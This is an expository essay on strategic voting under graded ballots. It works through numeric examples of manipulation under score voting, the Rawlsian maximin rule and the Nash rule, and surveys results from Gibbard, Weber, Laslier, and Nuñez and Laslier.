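# Strategic voting with graded ballots: how voters manipulate score voting and Rawlsian rules when they know little about others

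## Graded ballots, three ways to combine them, and what counts as manipulation

On a graded (or cardinal) ballot the voter gives every option a number, rather than only putting the options in order as on a ranked ballot. Diving judges use graded ballots, as do hiring committees that score candidates and websites that collect star ratings. Grades carry more information than a ranking, but they also give the voter more ways to misreport. For example, a judge who quite likes one diver may mark that diver down to protect a favourite. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, call this strategic voting or manipulation. Whether it works depends on the rule that combines the grades and on what the voter knows about the other ballots. How much harm it does depends, more than one might expect, on how one measures harm.

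### Three voters, four options

Suppose three voters must choose one of four options. The first three rows show each voter's utilities, meaning how much they want each option, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Lowest | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
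| Product | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |

Each voter's favourite option has a utility of 1 and their least liked has a utility of 0. The numbers in between have an exact meaning, which comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk. Voter 1 gives B 0.6 because voter 1 is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of D. The philosopher Allan Gibbard's 1977 paper *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* uses the same method to define when a voter prefers one uncertain result to another. The method also suits a voter who is unsure how others will vote, since that voter is choosing between gambles and a ranking alone does not settle which gamble is better. A sincere ballot reports these utilities.

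Score voting, sometimes called range voting or the utilitarian rule, elects the option with the highest sum of grades. If everyone is sincere, B wins with 1.8 to A's 1.7. The Rawlsian rule, or maximin, elects the option whose lowest grade is highest. B wins again, because its lowest grade is 0.5 and A's is 0.3. The Nash rule elects the option with the highest product of grades, and B wins with 0.21 to 0.12. All three rules elect B even though it is nobody's favourite.

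All three rules still choose B if voter 3 is replaced by a voter with utilities of 0, 0.5, 0.4 and 1. B still has a sum of 1.8, a minimum of 0.5 and a product of 0.21. The runner-up is now C, with a sum of 1.6, a minimum of 0.2 and a product of 0.08.

The name "Rawlsian" is loose. John Rawls did argue for giving priority to the worst-off, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* article notes that he was concerned with primary goods, not welfare. Primary goods are things like income and health that people need whatever else they want. Rawls also endorsed a refinement called leximin, which compares the next-lowest grades if two options tie on the lowest, and so on up.

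The rules can easily disagree in other cases. In a textbook example from the economist Hervé Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism*, where utilities run up to 10, five office workers must share one music programme. One programme gives them 10, 6, 1, 1 and 0, and another gives them 0, 6, 6, 1 and 3. The first has the higher sum, 18 to 16. Leximin chooses the second. The two lowest grades are 0 and 1 for both programmes, but the third lowest is 3 for the second and 1 for the first. The programmes tie under the Nash rule, because each includes a 0, which makes its product 0.

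Moulin also shows how the three rules are related. He requires that a comparison of two outcomes ignore people who fare the same in both, that it not depend on the unit in which everyone's utility is measured, and that a transfer of utility that narrows the gap between two people never make an outcome worse. The continuous rankings of outcomes that meet these conditions form a single family with one parameter. The plain sum is at one end, and moving the parameter away from it gives more weight to people who are badly off. Leximin is the limit at the other end. The product lies between the two, and in this sense the Nash rule is a compromise between them.

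### Why everyone needs the same scale

Preferences over gambles fix a person's utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit, much as temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Voter 1 could therefore write 10, 6, 2 and 0 and express exactly the same preferences. A's sum would rise to 10.7 and B's only to 7.2, so score voting would elect A, voter 1's favourite. Under the Rawlsian rule, voter 1 gains by shrinking the scale instead. If voter 1 writes 0.1, 0.06, 0.02 and 0, then A's lowest grade is 0.1 and B's is 0.06, so A wins.

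Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, makes the general point that sums favour people with magnified utilities, while minimums follow the concerns of people with shrunken ones. Rescaling doesn't change the winner under the Nash rule, since multiplying one voter's grades by ten multiplies every option's product by ten. But the winner does depend on where zero is, as Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka (2022) point out in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*. If voter 2 adds 1 to every grade, A's product becomes 1 × 1.3 × 0.4 = 0.52 and B's becomes 0.6 × 1.7 × 0.5 = 0.51, so A wins. Score voting would still elect B, because every option's sum goes up by 1.

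The usual remedy is to normalise by setting each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. Adding up the normalised values is called relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive this method from weakened versions of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, the result that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable demands. Score voting with sincere ballots on a 0 to 1 scale is relative utilitarianism in practice.

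This leaves open which options supply the "best" and the "worst". Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, compare two answers, the options on the menu and all the options that are possible in the setting. They use an example from the economist David Pearce. Under plan x, four children get 1001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under plan y, the four get 1000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If x and y are the whole menu, each of the four has x at 1 and y at 0, the fifth has the reverse, and x wins by four to one. If the scale also covers conceivable plans in which one of the other children dies instead, the lost toy makes almost no difference to the four children's scores, and y wins with a sum of nearly 5. Peitler and Schlag prove that each answer follows from relaxing a different one of Arrow's conditions. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency*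 (2024), Dhillon and Mertens side with the wider set, assuming that the alternatives include each person's best and worst in the "universal" set.

Election organizers can collect grades only for the options on the ballot, so the menu version is the practical one. The table above uses it, so each voter's four grades include both a 0 and a 1. The drawback of this version is that the same grade can mean different things when the menu changes.

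Even after normalisation, voter 1's 0.6 and voter 2's 0.6 may not be equal amounts of anything. Adding grades assumes that a gain of 0.1 is worth the same to everyone, and comparing lowest grades assumes that one person's level can be higher or lower than another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia article raises doubts about whether matching up everyone's best and worst is a fair way to make grades comparable. Matching them treats a person who is content with cheap food as no better off than a person whom only caviar will satisfy, once each gets what they want. Moulin thinks whether utilities can be compared depends on the problem. People can compare utility objectively if it is the distance from home to a planned facility, but there is no common scale for a taste for cake.

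The better defence of a fixed scale is fairness, which Aziz includes in his list of reasons, because the scale gives each voter an equal say. A "loss of welfare" in what follows is therefore a loss on a scale that treats voters equally by convention, not a measurement of happiness. The fixed scale also stops voters from outweighing others with enormous numbers, but they can still give false scores within it.

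### Manipulation and Gibbard's theorem

In the eighteenth century Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a ranked voting rule, now called the Borda count, in which each place on a ballot is worth one point more than the place below. The French Academy of Sciences tried it and dropped it because members could manipulate it. Borda replied, "My scheme is intended for only honest men" (*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, 2021).

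*Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) proves a theorem about what Gibbard called game forms. A game form is any procedure in which each participant picks an action and the combination of actions determines the outcome. An action is dominant for a participant if it serves them at least as well as any other action would, whatever the others do. The theorem states that if a game form leaves nothing to chance, can produce three or more outcomes, and has no dictator who can force whichever outcome they like, then somebody with some set of preferences has no dominant action, so their best move depends on what the others do.

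The more familiar version, which the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, is that any such rule for ranked ballots is open to manipulation. But an action in a game form need not be a ranking, and writing four numbers between 0 and 1 also counts. As Vlek (2009) stresses in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of seminar slides, a game form does not specify which action is the honest one. For graded ballots, the honest action is to report one's true utilities. If that were always best, every voter would have a dominant action whatever their utilities, and Gibbard showed that this cannot happen. So although numbers that are comparable between people offer a way round Arrow's theorem, they don't offer a way round Gibbard's.

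Under score voting, if voters 2 and 3 are sincere, they give A a total of 0.7 and B a total of 1.2, so voter 1 can get A elected only by grading B at least 0.5 below A. If voters 2 and 3 instead each give C 0.9, B 0.5 and nothing to A or D, A cannot win. Voter 1's best hope is then B, which needs a grade of at least 0.8 from voter 1 to catch C. Voter 1 cannot meet both requirements with one ballot.

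The theorem shows that manipulation is possible, but not how often it happens. Vlek's slides list ignorance and integrity among the reasons people who could manipulate do not. The theorem also applies only once there is a fixed way to break ties, since a tie is not yet an outcome. It doesn't cover rules that use chance, and under some of those, voters can never gain by voting dishonestly.

Manipulation here means casting an insincere ballot because it brings, or may bring, an outcome the voter prefers. The word need not imply anything sinister. Ianovski and colleagues observe that it covers the supporter of a small party who votes for a larger one to avoid wasting a vote.

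### What the voter knows

An insincere ballot matters only if it is pivotal, meaning that it changes the winner. To judge whether it will be, a voter has to consider the possible combinations of other people's ballots, which are called the voter's information set.

With full knowledge, the set has one member. Voter 1 knows that the others' grades add up to 0.7, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0, and can work out the result of any ballot before casting it. Much of the theory assumes full knowledge, which critics call unrealistic. Ianovski and colleagues agree for political elections but defend the assumption for small panels, where a person could ask colleagues how they plan to rank the job candidates.

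More often the voter has a poll or some other estimate. The set then contains many combinations, perhaps with a probability for each. *Bayesian Vote Manipulation* (2012) models manipulators who have only probabilistic knowledge of the sincere voters' preferences. A voter who has probabilities can pick the ballot with the highest expected utility. Under a stricter test that needs no probabilities, an insincere ballot is safe if it does at least as well as the sincere one for every combination in the set and better for at least one. A ballot can pass the first test and fail the second, because a small risk of a worse outcome may be worth taking.

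A voter who knows nothing about the other voters must treat every combination of their ballots as possible. In *The Welfare Economics of Tactical Voting in Democracies*, Demeze, Moyouwou and Pongou (2016) describe it as well known that people vote sincerely when they know little or nothing of each other's preferences. They are writing about ranked rules, and graded ballots need a separate argument because a voter can exaggerate a grade without changing the order of any two options.

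### What manipulation costs everyone else

Suppose voter 1 knows the other two ballots and gives B a 0 instead of 0.6. Under score voting, the totals become 1.7 for A and 1.2 for B, so A wins. The social cost is the welfare of the sincere winner minus the welfare of the actual winner. Both must be measured by true utilities, because A looks like the clear winner on the ballots as cast and the loss can't be seen from them.

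| Measure, by true utilities | B wins (sincere) | A wins (manipulated) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, all voters | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Sum, voters 2 and 3 only | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Lowest utility | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Society loses about 6% of its welfare as measured by the sum and 40% as measured by the minimum. The second row counts only the honest voters' loss, as *Bayesian Vote Manipulation* does, and that loss is 42%. The loss in the sum over all voters looks small mostly because voter 1's gain of 0.4 cancels voter 2's loss of 0.4, leaving only voter 3's loss of 0.1.

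Simulations often record instead the share of elections that the best option wins. When "best" means the highest sum of utilities, the social scientist Aki Lehtinen calls this share utilitarian efficiency. By this measure, voter 1's manipulation is a complete failure for society, exactly as bad as one that elected D, though the loss with D would have been 0.8 instead of 0.1. The measure makes sense if there is a right answer and all wrong answers are equally bad, as in a contest where one athlete really was the best. It is far too harsh for choosing a restaurant.

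Demeze and colleagues count the voters who gain and lose, which avoids adding utilities across people. Here one gains and two lose. In their own example, three of seven voters prefer a to b to c, two prefer b to c to a, and two prefer c to b to a. If everyone votes sincerely for a single favourite, a wins with three votes. If the two supporters of b switch to c, then c wins and four of the seven are better off, so manipulation can help more voters than it hurts.

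The measures so far evaluate the winner that a given set of ballots produces. The price of anarchy measures how bad the outcome can be when every voter is strategic. It is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a set of ballots that no voter can improve on by changing only their own. (*Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (2021) uses a difference instead of a ratio and starts from the truthful winner.) The ballots after voter 1's manipulation are not counted because they are not an equilibrium. Voter 2 can make B win again by giving B a 1 and A a 0.

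In the worst equilibrium of score voting in this example, all three voters give D a 1 and everything else a 0. D has 3 points, and no voter can gain by changing their ballot alone, because one ballot cannot bring D below 2 or lift another option above 1. The price of anarchy is 1.8 divided by 1.0, or 1.8. If welfare means the lowest utility, it is 0.5 divided by 0, which is unbounded. *How Bad is Selfish Doodle Voting?* (Anthony and Chung, 2018) also finds unbounded ratios in a more natural setting, polls where people mark time slots yes or no.

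Two voters are electing an option that they both rate at 0, which is an implausible forecast. The price of anarchy is only as informative as the equilibria used to compute it. In *How Bad Is Selfish Voting?*, Branzei, Caragiannis and colleagues (2013) count only equilibria that voters can reach through a sequence of rational moves, and even then the results are very good for plurality voting and very bad for the Borda count. Demeze and colleagues require that no group of voters could do better by changing ballots together. The unanimous vote for D fails that test because voters 1 and 2 could do better by agreeing on B.

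## Score voting: why strategic voters give only top and bottom marks

Voter 1 can stop B from winning by giving A a 1 and everything else a 0. The same ballot backfires if voter 3 is the variant voter, whose utilities are 0, 0.5, 0.4 and 1. The other two ballots then total 0.3 for A, 1.2 for B, 1.4 for C and 1.0 for D. Voter 1's ballot raises A to 1.3, but C wins with 1.4. Voter 1 values C at only 0.2, and a sincere ballot would have elected B, which voter 1 values at 0.6. No ballot from voter 1 could have elected A, because A's total cannot exceed 1.3.

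Voter 1 can tell the two cases apart only by knowing the other ballots. Smith (2005), in *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems*, gives a strategy for a voter who knows every other ballot. The voter gives top marks to their favorite option that can still win and to every option they like better, and bottom marks to the rest. Voter 1 therefore gives a 1 to A alone in the original profile, and to both A and B in the variant, where B wins. Some ballots with middle grades do equally well, but none does better.

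### The chance that a grade matters

Voters in a large election can't know how everyone else will vote, but they may have some idea of which options are in contention. *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Myerson and Weber, 1993) bases its theory on these beliefs, and *Approval Voting* (Weber, 1995) sets out the individual voter's problem.

Suppose voter 1 is one of many thousands and thinks the race between A and B is close. The gap between their totals might be anything from 300 points one way to 300 points the other. One ballot can shift that gap by at most a point, so it can change the winner only if the gap is no larger than that. Gaps within this small range are all about equally likely, so the chance of changing the winner is proportional to the difference between the two grades. A ballot that gives A 1 and B 0.6 has 40% of the chance of one that gives A 1 and B 0.

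Let p(i, j) be the chance that a full point of difference between options i and j decides which of them wins. Let g stand for the voter's grades and u for the voter's utilities. The expected gain from casting the ballot is then

gain = sum over all pairs i, j of p(i, j) × (g(i) − g(j)) × (u(i) − u(j)).

Multiplying this out and collecting the terms that contain the same grade gives

gain = sum over all options i of g(i) × r(i),

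where r(i) is the sum, over every other option j, of p(i, j) × (u(i) − u(j)). Weber calls r(i) the voter's prospective ranking of the option. It does not contain any grades, so each extra tenth of a point for an option is worth exactly as much as the tenth before. If r(i) is positive, the voter should keep adding points until the scale runs out at 1. If it is negative, the voter should go down to 0. A middle grade can match the two ends when r(i) is exactly zero, but it can never beat both.

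For voter 1 and option B,

r(B) = −0.4 × p(A, B) + 0.4 × p(B, C) + 0.6 × p(B, D).

A close race between A and B gives the voter a reason to mark B down, and a close race between B and either C or D gives a reason to mark B up. The same voter should therefore give B a 0 in the original profile, where A and B lead, and a 1 in the variant, where B and C lead.

The derivation leaves out ties among three or more options and treats the p's as fixed regardless of what the voter does. Both assumptions are reasonable when there are thousands of voters, but poor when there are only three.

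### Voters who know nothing

A voter with no idea how the others will vote has no reason to think any race is closer than another, so all the p's are equal. The prospective ranking of an option is then proportional to its utility minus the voter's average utility over all the options. The best ballot therefore gives top marks to every option above the average and bottom marks to every option below it. Voter 1's average is 0.45, so A and B get a 1 and C and D get a 0.

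Weber notes that when all races are equally likely, a voter's best plurality vote is for their favourite and their best Borda ballot is their true ranking. Under score voting, however, even a voter who knows nothing about the others has a reason to exaggerate. Voter 1's four utilities differ from their average by +0.55, +0.15, −0.25 and −0.45. Multiplying each difference by the candidate's grade and adding the results gives a ballot's value, up to a common factor. The above-average ballot has a value of 0.70, the sincere ballot 0.59, and a ballot with a 1 for A alone 0.55, so voter 1 does better with the sincere ballot than by supporting only A.

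Exaggerating this way helps on average, but it can do worse than the sincere ballot. If the others' scores total 0.7 for A, 1.0 for B and very little for C and D, voter 1's sincere ballot elects A by 1.7 to 1.6, but raising B to 1 elects B. Raising B is still a good choice when voter 1 doesn't know how the others will vote, because voter 1 has more to lose from C or D beating B than from B beating A.

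If all three voters follow the above-average rule, this does no harm. Voter 2's average is 0.5, so voter 2 gives top marks to B and C. Voter 3's average is 0.475 in both the original profile and the variant, so voter 3 gives top marks to B and D. B gets 3 points and the other options get 1 each.

If each voter instead gives top marks to a favourite and zero to the rest, A, C and D get one point each and B comes last with none. If a fair draw breaks the tie in the original profile, voter 1 has an expected utility of 0.4, voter 2 about 0.43 and voter 3 about 0.47. All three would have been better off with B.

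Weber also calculates how well uninformed voters do as a group under different rules. He assumes a large electorate and three options, with utilities that are independent of one another and equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. On his measure, 0% is no better than picking an option at random, and 100% means always electing the option with the highest average utility. Above-average ballots reach 87.5%, the Borda count 86.6% and votes for favourites only 75%. With ten options, his formula for favourites-only voting gives about 50%.

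### Voters who have seen a poll

When a poll suggests that some options are likelier to win than others, the cut-off changes. Smith (2009), in *Range voting optimal strategy theorem*, assumes that the chance of a tie between two options is proportional to the product of their chances of winning. Under this assumption, the voter should give top marks to every option whose utility exceeds the expected utility of the winner. Smith traces this result to work by Hoffman, Merrill, and Brams and Fishburn in the late 1970s and early 1980s. If all options are equally likely to win, the cut-off is the plain average of their utilities. If voter 1 thinks B has a 90% chance and A a 10% chance, the cut-off is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64, just above B's utility of 0.6.

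In a very large electorate the voter does not need any probabilities. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, studies approval voting, where 0 and 1 are the only grades and the option with the most 1s wins. His rule, since known as the leader rule, needs only the names of the expected winner and the expected runner-up:

- Approve every option you prefer to the expected winner, and no option you like less.
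- Approve the expected winner too if you prefer it to the runner-up.

Laslier derives the rule by assuming that the count misses each vote with some small probability, which makes ties possible. Suppose B leads, A is second and C is third. C can tie for first with B only if A falls behind them both, and C can tie for first with A only if B falls behind them both. Because B starts ahead of A, the second tie becomes vanishingly rare compared with the first as the electorate grows. The voter should therefore grade C, and every other option except the leader, by comparing it with B alone. The voter should grade B by comparing it with A, its most likely rival. Since a single possible tie dominates each decision, only the order of the voter's preferences matters, not their strength.

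In the running example, suppose that 36% of a large electorate has voter 1's utilities, 32% has voter 2's and 32% has voter 3's. A poll of sincere grades gives averages of 0.600 for B, 0.584 for A, 0.392 for C and 0.320 for D. Under the rule, voters of the first type approve only A, because they like A better than the leader, B. Voters of the second type approve C and B, and those of the third approve D and B. B wins with 64% to A's 36%. The first type casts the same ballot that elected A in the three-voter case, but this time the other two types raise B to 1 and cut A to 0.

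The result also matches the poll, with B first and A second, so nobody has a reason to vote differently next time. B is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. Laslier proves that if a Condorcet winner exists and has a single closest rival, the large election has exactly one equilibrium, and the Condorcet winner wins it. If there is no Condorcet winner, some option can always beat the announced leader, and an equilibrium then requires a tie among the front-runners or for second place.

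Ballots cast under the leader rule are insincere in the sense used here because they misreport utilities. Voter 1, for example, values B at 0.6 but scores it 0 or 1. Scholars of approval voting call such ballots sincere because they never put a worse option above a better one.

More unusual beliefs about which races will be close can lead voters to score a candidate above one they prefer. In Weber's example, applied to voter 1, the only possible close races are A against B and C against D, and they are equally likely. Voter 1 should then give top marks to A and C and bottom marks to B and D, even though B is worth three times as much to them as C. Weber thinks such beliefs are implausible, because a voter who thinks B is far more likely than C to be in a close race with A should normally think the same about a close race with D. Voters whose beliefs are consistent in this way never score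 a candidate above one they prefer.

In *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots*, Endriss examines whether voters who know all the other approval ballots can gain from the same scrambling, here approving an option while skipping one they prefer. With three options it never helps. With four, suppose a voter's second and fourth choices have 10 approvals each and the first and third have 9. Approving the first and third choices creates a four-way tie that no order-keeping ballot can produce, but it is hard to see why a voter would want it. If a fair draw breaks ties, the four-way tie beats the three-way tie from approving only the first choice only if the third choice is better than the average of the other three. But then the second choice is better still, and the voter can elect it outright by approving the top two.

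### How score voting turns into approval voting

If the best grades are always 0 and 1, strategic voters seem to have no use for the grades in between. Dhillon and Mertens expected voters under relative utilitarianism to use only the ends of the scale, except perhaps in very small groups, and concluded that the method would in practice be approval voting.

Nuñez and Laslier (2014) prove this for large electorates in *Preference intensity representation*. They use Myerson and Weber's idea of equilibrium, in which voters cast their best ballots given their beliefs about close races, and the resulting totals are consistent with those beliefs. However many grades the scale has, every equilibrium under score voting has a counterpart under approval voting with the same beliefs and the same likely winners, and vice versa.

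The proof rests on what Nuñez and Laslier call extremal ballots. These are ballots that are not blends of other ballots and do not give every option the same grade. Voter 1's sincere ballot of 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 is a blend:

| Ballot | Share | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 40% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 40% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

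Because the expected gain is linear in the grades, the sincere ballot is worth the weighted average of the other three. If it is a best ballot in some equilibrium, none of the three can be worth more, so all of them must be worth the same. A thousand voters who cast it could then split up, with 400 approving A, 400 approving A and B, and 200 approving A, B and C. Every option's total would stay the same, so voters' beliefs would still be correct and no other voter would have a reason to change. Repeating this step replaces every blended ballot in the equilibrium with ballots made up of 0s and top marks, which are the ballots of approval voting.

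An example from Weber's survey shows the correspondence between approval and score voting. Suppose 30% of voters have utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 for options X, Y and Z, another 30% have 0.9, 1 and 0, and the remaining 40% want only Z. In one equilibrium under approval voting, a third of the first two groups approve both X and Y and everyone else approves only their favourite, so each option gets 40%. Voters in the first two groups are indifferent about approving their second choice because they think a tie between X and Y is nine times as likely as a tie between their second choice and Z. The difference in utility is 0.1 in the first tie and 0.9 in the second, so the two effects cancel. Under score voting, everyone in the first two groups could instead give their second choice a grade of one third, and the totals would again be 40% each.

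Under cumulative voting, each voter has a fixed number of points to divide among the options. Nuñez and Laslier show that strategic voters cast extremal ballots, which put every point on one option, so the rule becomes equivalent to plurality voting rather than approval voting. In Weber's example, plurality voting has an equilibrium in which Z wins outright although 60% of the voters rate it at 0, and approval voting does not.

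Some people argue that ballots should allow only 0 and 1, because voters who use the middle of the scale have less influence than those who don't. The ignorant voter 1's sincere ballot, for example, uses the middle of the scale and is worth 16% less than the best one. *Generalizations of Divisor Methods to Approval and Score Voting* (2017) describes this argument and rejects it, on the ground that voters should be free to give grades that are not in their strategic interest. *Utilitarian Approval Voting* (July 2026) proposes letting voters grade on a full scale and having the counting system turn the grades into approvals at an optimal threshold. The equivalence theorem does not settle whether ballots should allow middle grades, since it applies only if everyone is strategic, and many real voters use middle grades.

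### When a middle grade is best

With few voters, the gain is no longer linear in the grades, and the best ballot may include a middle grade. Suppose voter 1 knows voter 2's ballot but thinks voter 3 is equally likely to be the original voter or the variant.

| Voter 1's grades for A, B, C, D | Winner, original profile | Winner, variant | Voter 1's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0 (sincere) | B | B | 0.6 |
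| 1, 0, 0, 0 | A | C | 0.6 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | B | B | 0.6 |
| 1, 0.4, 0, 0 | A | B | 0.8 |

A grade of 0.4 for B is low enough to let A win in the original profile and high enough to keep C from winning in the variant. With C at 0, any grade for B between 0.2 and 0.5 achieves both, and no ballot of only 0s and 1s can. This ballot is also safe, since it never does worse than the sincere one. The linear formula fails here because B's grade changes the winner only at 0.2 and 0.5, whereas uncertainty about thousands of ballots would spread such points evenly over the scale.

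Smith gives another case in which an intermediate grade is best, though less is at stake. A voter with utilities of 1, 0.832 and 0 for three options knows one of the other two ballots, and the remaining ballot consists of random grades. In his simulations of 25 million elections for each grade, giving the middle option 0.58 yields an expected utility of 0.851, compared with 0.844 for an honest 0.83 and about 0.836 for either 0 or 1.

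Middle grades can even be part of an equilibrium. Nuñez and Laslier give an example with seven voters, three options X, Y and Z, and grades of 0, 1 or 2. Three voters give X a 2 and the other options 0. Two voters, whose utilities for X, Y and Z are 0, 6 and 1, give Y a 2, Z a 1 and X a 0. The sixth voter gives Z a 2 and the other options 0. The seventh gives Z a 2, X a 0 and Y a random grade. X and Z tie on 6 points, while Y has 4, 5 or 6.

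Each of the two voters who want Y does best to give Z a 1. Z then ties with X, or with both X and Y if Y also reaches 6, which is worth 1.11 to the voter on average. If the voter gave Z a 2, Z would win outright, which is worth 1. If the voter gave Z a 0, X would win unless Y tied with it, which is also worth 1 on average. An earlier version of Nuñez and Laslier's work, *Overstating*, adds that in small elections, offering more grades still makes no significant difference to which options can win.

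### What one manipulator can cost the others

However many people vote, a single manipulator can lower the total utility of the others by at most one full grade range, which here is 1 point. Let W be the option that wins if everyone is sincere and M the one that wins after the manipulation. Write T(W) and T(M) for the totals that the other voters give them, and g(W) and g(M) for the manipulator's false grades. Since M wins,

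T(M) + g(M) ≥ T(W) + g(W), and so T(W) − T(M) ≤ g(M) − g(W) ≤ 1.

The last step holds because both grades lie between 0 and 1. The other voters are sincere, so T(W) − T(M) is their true loss. In the running example, voters 2 and 3 lose 0.5, which is half of the limit. Any gain to the manipulator reduces society's net loss, so that loss is largest when the manipulator hardly cares about the outcome but exaggerates anyway.

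*Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) gives an example very close to the limit. On a scale from 0 to 100, 98 voters rate A one point above B, and a 99th voter gives A 0 and B 100, so B wins by two points. The example is meant as an objection to score voting, because one strategic voter overrules everyone else. The objection is strong if what counts is the number of people who lose. Measured by utility, though, each of the 98 loses a hundredth of the scale, and together they lose 0.98 of it.

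The bound limits the net loss, not any one person's loss. If the other voters are divided almost evenly between two options they feel strongly about, a single false ballot can take 0.9 from half of them and give 0.9 to the other half. The bound also assumes that the others vote sincerely, and it grows with the number of manipulators. By the same proof, ten manipulators can reduce everyone else's total by up to 10 points.

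When a majority manipulates, the loss in total utility can be large. Suppose 55 voters have utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 for X, Y and Z, and 45 have 0.1, 1 and 0. With sincere ballots, Y wins by 94.5 to 59.5. After a poll shows Y ahead of X, all 100 voters follow the leader rule. The 55 approve only X, the 45 approve only Y, and X wins. Total utility falls from 94.5 to 59.5, a loss of 37%. If the voters know nothing about each other, the 55 approve both X and Y, because both are above their average utility for the three candidates, and Y wins by 100 to 55.

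## The Rawlsian rule: one low mark can block an option

Under the Rawlsian rule an option's score is its lowest grade, so a single voter can set it. In the running example B wins with 0.5, voter 3's grade, and A comes second with 0.3, voter 2's grade. Voter 1 prefers A and can make it win by giving B any grade below 0.3. A blocking grade is one that becomes an option's lowest and puts that option behind another the voter likes better.

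Suppose voter 1 reports 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0 instead of 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The table gives each option's lowest grade in the original profile and then in the variant, where voter 3's utilities are 0, 0.5, 0.4 and 1.

| Lowest grade | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, voters 2 and 3 only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | |
| Original, voter 1 sincere | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Original, voter 1 exaggerates | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | A |
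| Variant, voters 2 and 3 only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | |
| Variant, voter 1 sincere | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | B |
| Variant, voter 1 exaggerates | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | B |

In the original profile, voter 1's ballot makes A win instead of B, and the worst-off voter's true utility falls from 0.5 to 0.3. In the variant, B still wins because voter 3 gives A a 0, and voter 1 is no worse off for trying. Score voting was harder to manipulate safely, since a voter unsure which case applied had to choose a grade for B between 0.2 and 0.5. Under the Rawlsian rule, voter 1 gets A when A can win and B when it can't, even without knowing that there are two cases.

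### Why lower grades never hurt the voter

This holds beyond the example. Let g(x) be the voter's own grade for option x and m(x) the lowest grade that anyone else gives it. The score of x is the smaller of g(x) and m(x).

Take an option x and a worse option y, which the voter grades lower, so g(y) is below g(x). The score of y is at most g(y). If x scores less than y, its score must also be below g(y), and therefore below g(x), so it must come from somebody else. A worse option y therefore beats a better option x only if m(x) is below g(y). It must also be below m(y), or y would not score more. When m(x) is below both, y does win the comparison, so the condition is exact:

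y beats x when m(x) < g(y) and m(x) < m(y).

The voter's grade for the better option does not appear in the condition. The voter affects the condition only through g(y), and a smaller g(y) makes it harder to meet.

Suppose the voter lowers every grade that is below the favourite's but keeps the options in the same order. If the new winner were worse for the voter than the old one, it would beat the old winner under the lowered grades. By the condition, it would also have beaten the old winner under the sincere grades, so the old winner could not have won. The winner therefore stays the same or gets better for the voter, whatever the other ballots contain.

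The argument sets ties aside, but the voter must take some care to avoid them. A ballot of 1, 0, 0 and 0 doesn't rank the last three options against each other. In the variant, it leaves all four options with a score of 0, and a fair draw among them is worth 0.45 to voter 1, while B is worth 0.6. The voter therefore needs to give the middle options small grades above 0.

How small a voter's low grades need to be depends on the grades others give. If those are all either 0 or at least 0.05, a voter can grade every option except the favourite above 0 and below 0.05, in order of preference. The winner is then the option they like most among those nobody else has graded 0. Knowing every other vote could not improve on that, because an option that someone else grades 0 can at best tie. A voter therefore gains almost nothing from finding out how others will vote, unlike under score voting.

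This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem, which implies that at least one voter has no ballot that is best whatever the others do. The ballot with middle marks of 0.1 and 0.01 is never worse than the sincere one, but a ballot with middle marks of 0.01 and 0.0001 is never worse than that, and it does better if somebody gives A 0.05. The middle marks can always be lowered further because there is no smallest positive number.

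Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, propose ranking such cases by how many other people's reports someone must know before they have a manipulation that can help them and cannot hurt them. The count is 0 for the Rawlsian rule with finely graded ballots. It is also 0 for an auction in which the highest bidder pays their own bid. Someone who bids an item's true value in such an auction gains nothing even by winning, so they risk nothing by bidding slightly less.

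The same temptation arises when a group divides goods so that the worst-off person gets as much value as possible. Because this rule helps whoever seems worst off, everybody has a reason to seem badly off. According to *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016), people gain by understating the value of what they receive and overstating the value of what goes to others. In one of its examples, somebody who values an item at 3 but reports 2.5 ends up with all of it.

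Maximin rules can also be manipulated when voters don't give grades. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) studies groups that must answer several yes-or-no questions together, where each member wants the group's answers to match their own on as many questions as possible. It proves that no strategy-proof rule can satisfy a maximin condition, which protects the member who disagrees most with the group's answers. In the proof, one member answers falsely and changes the group's answer on the third of six questions in their own favour.

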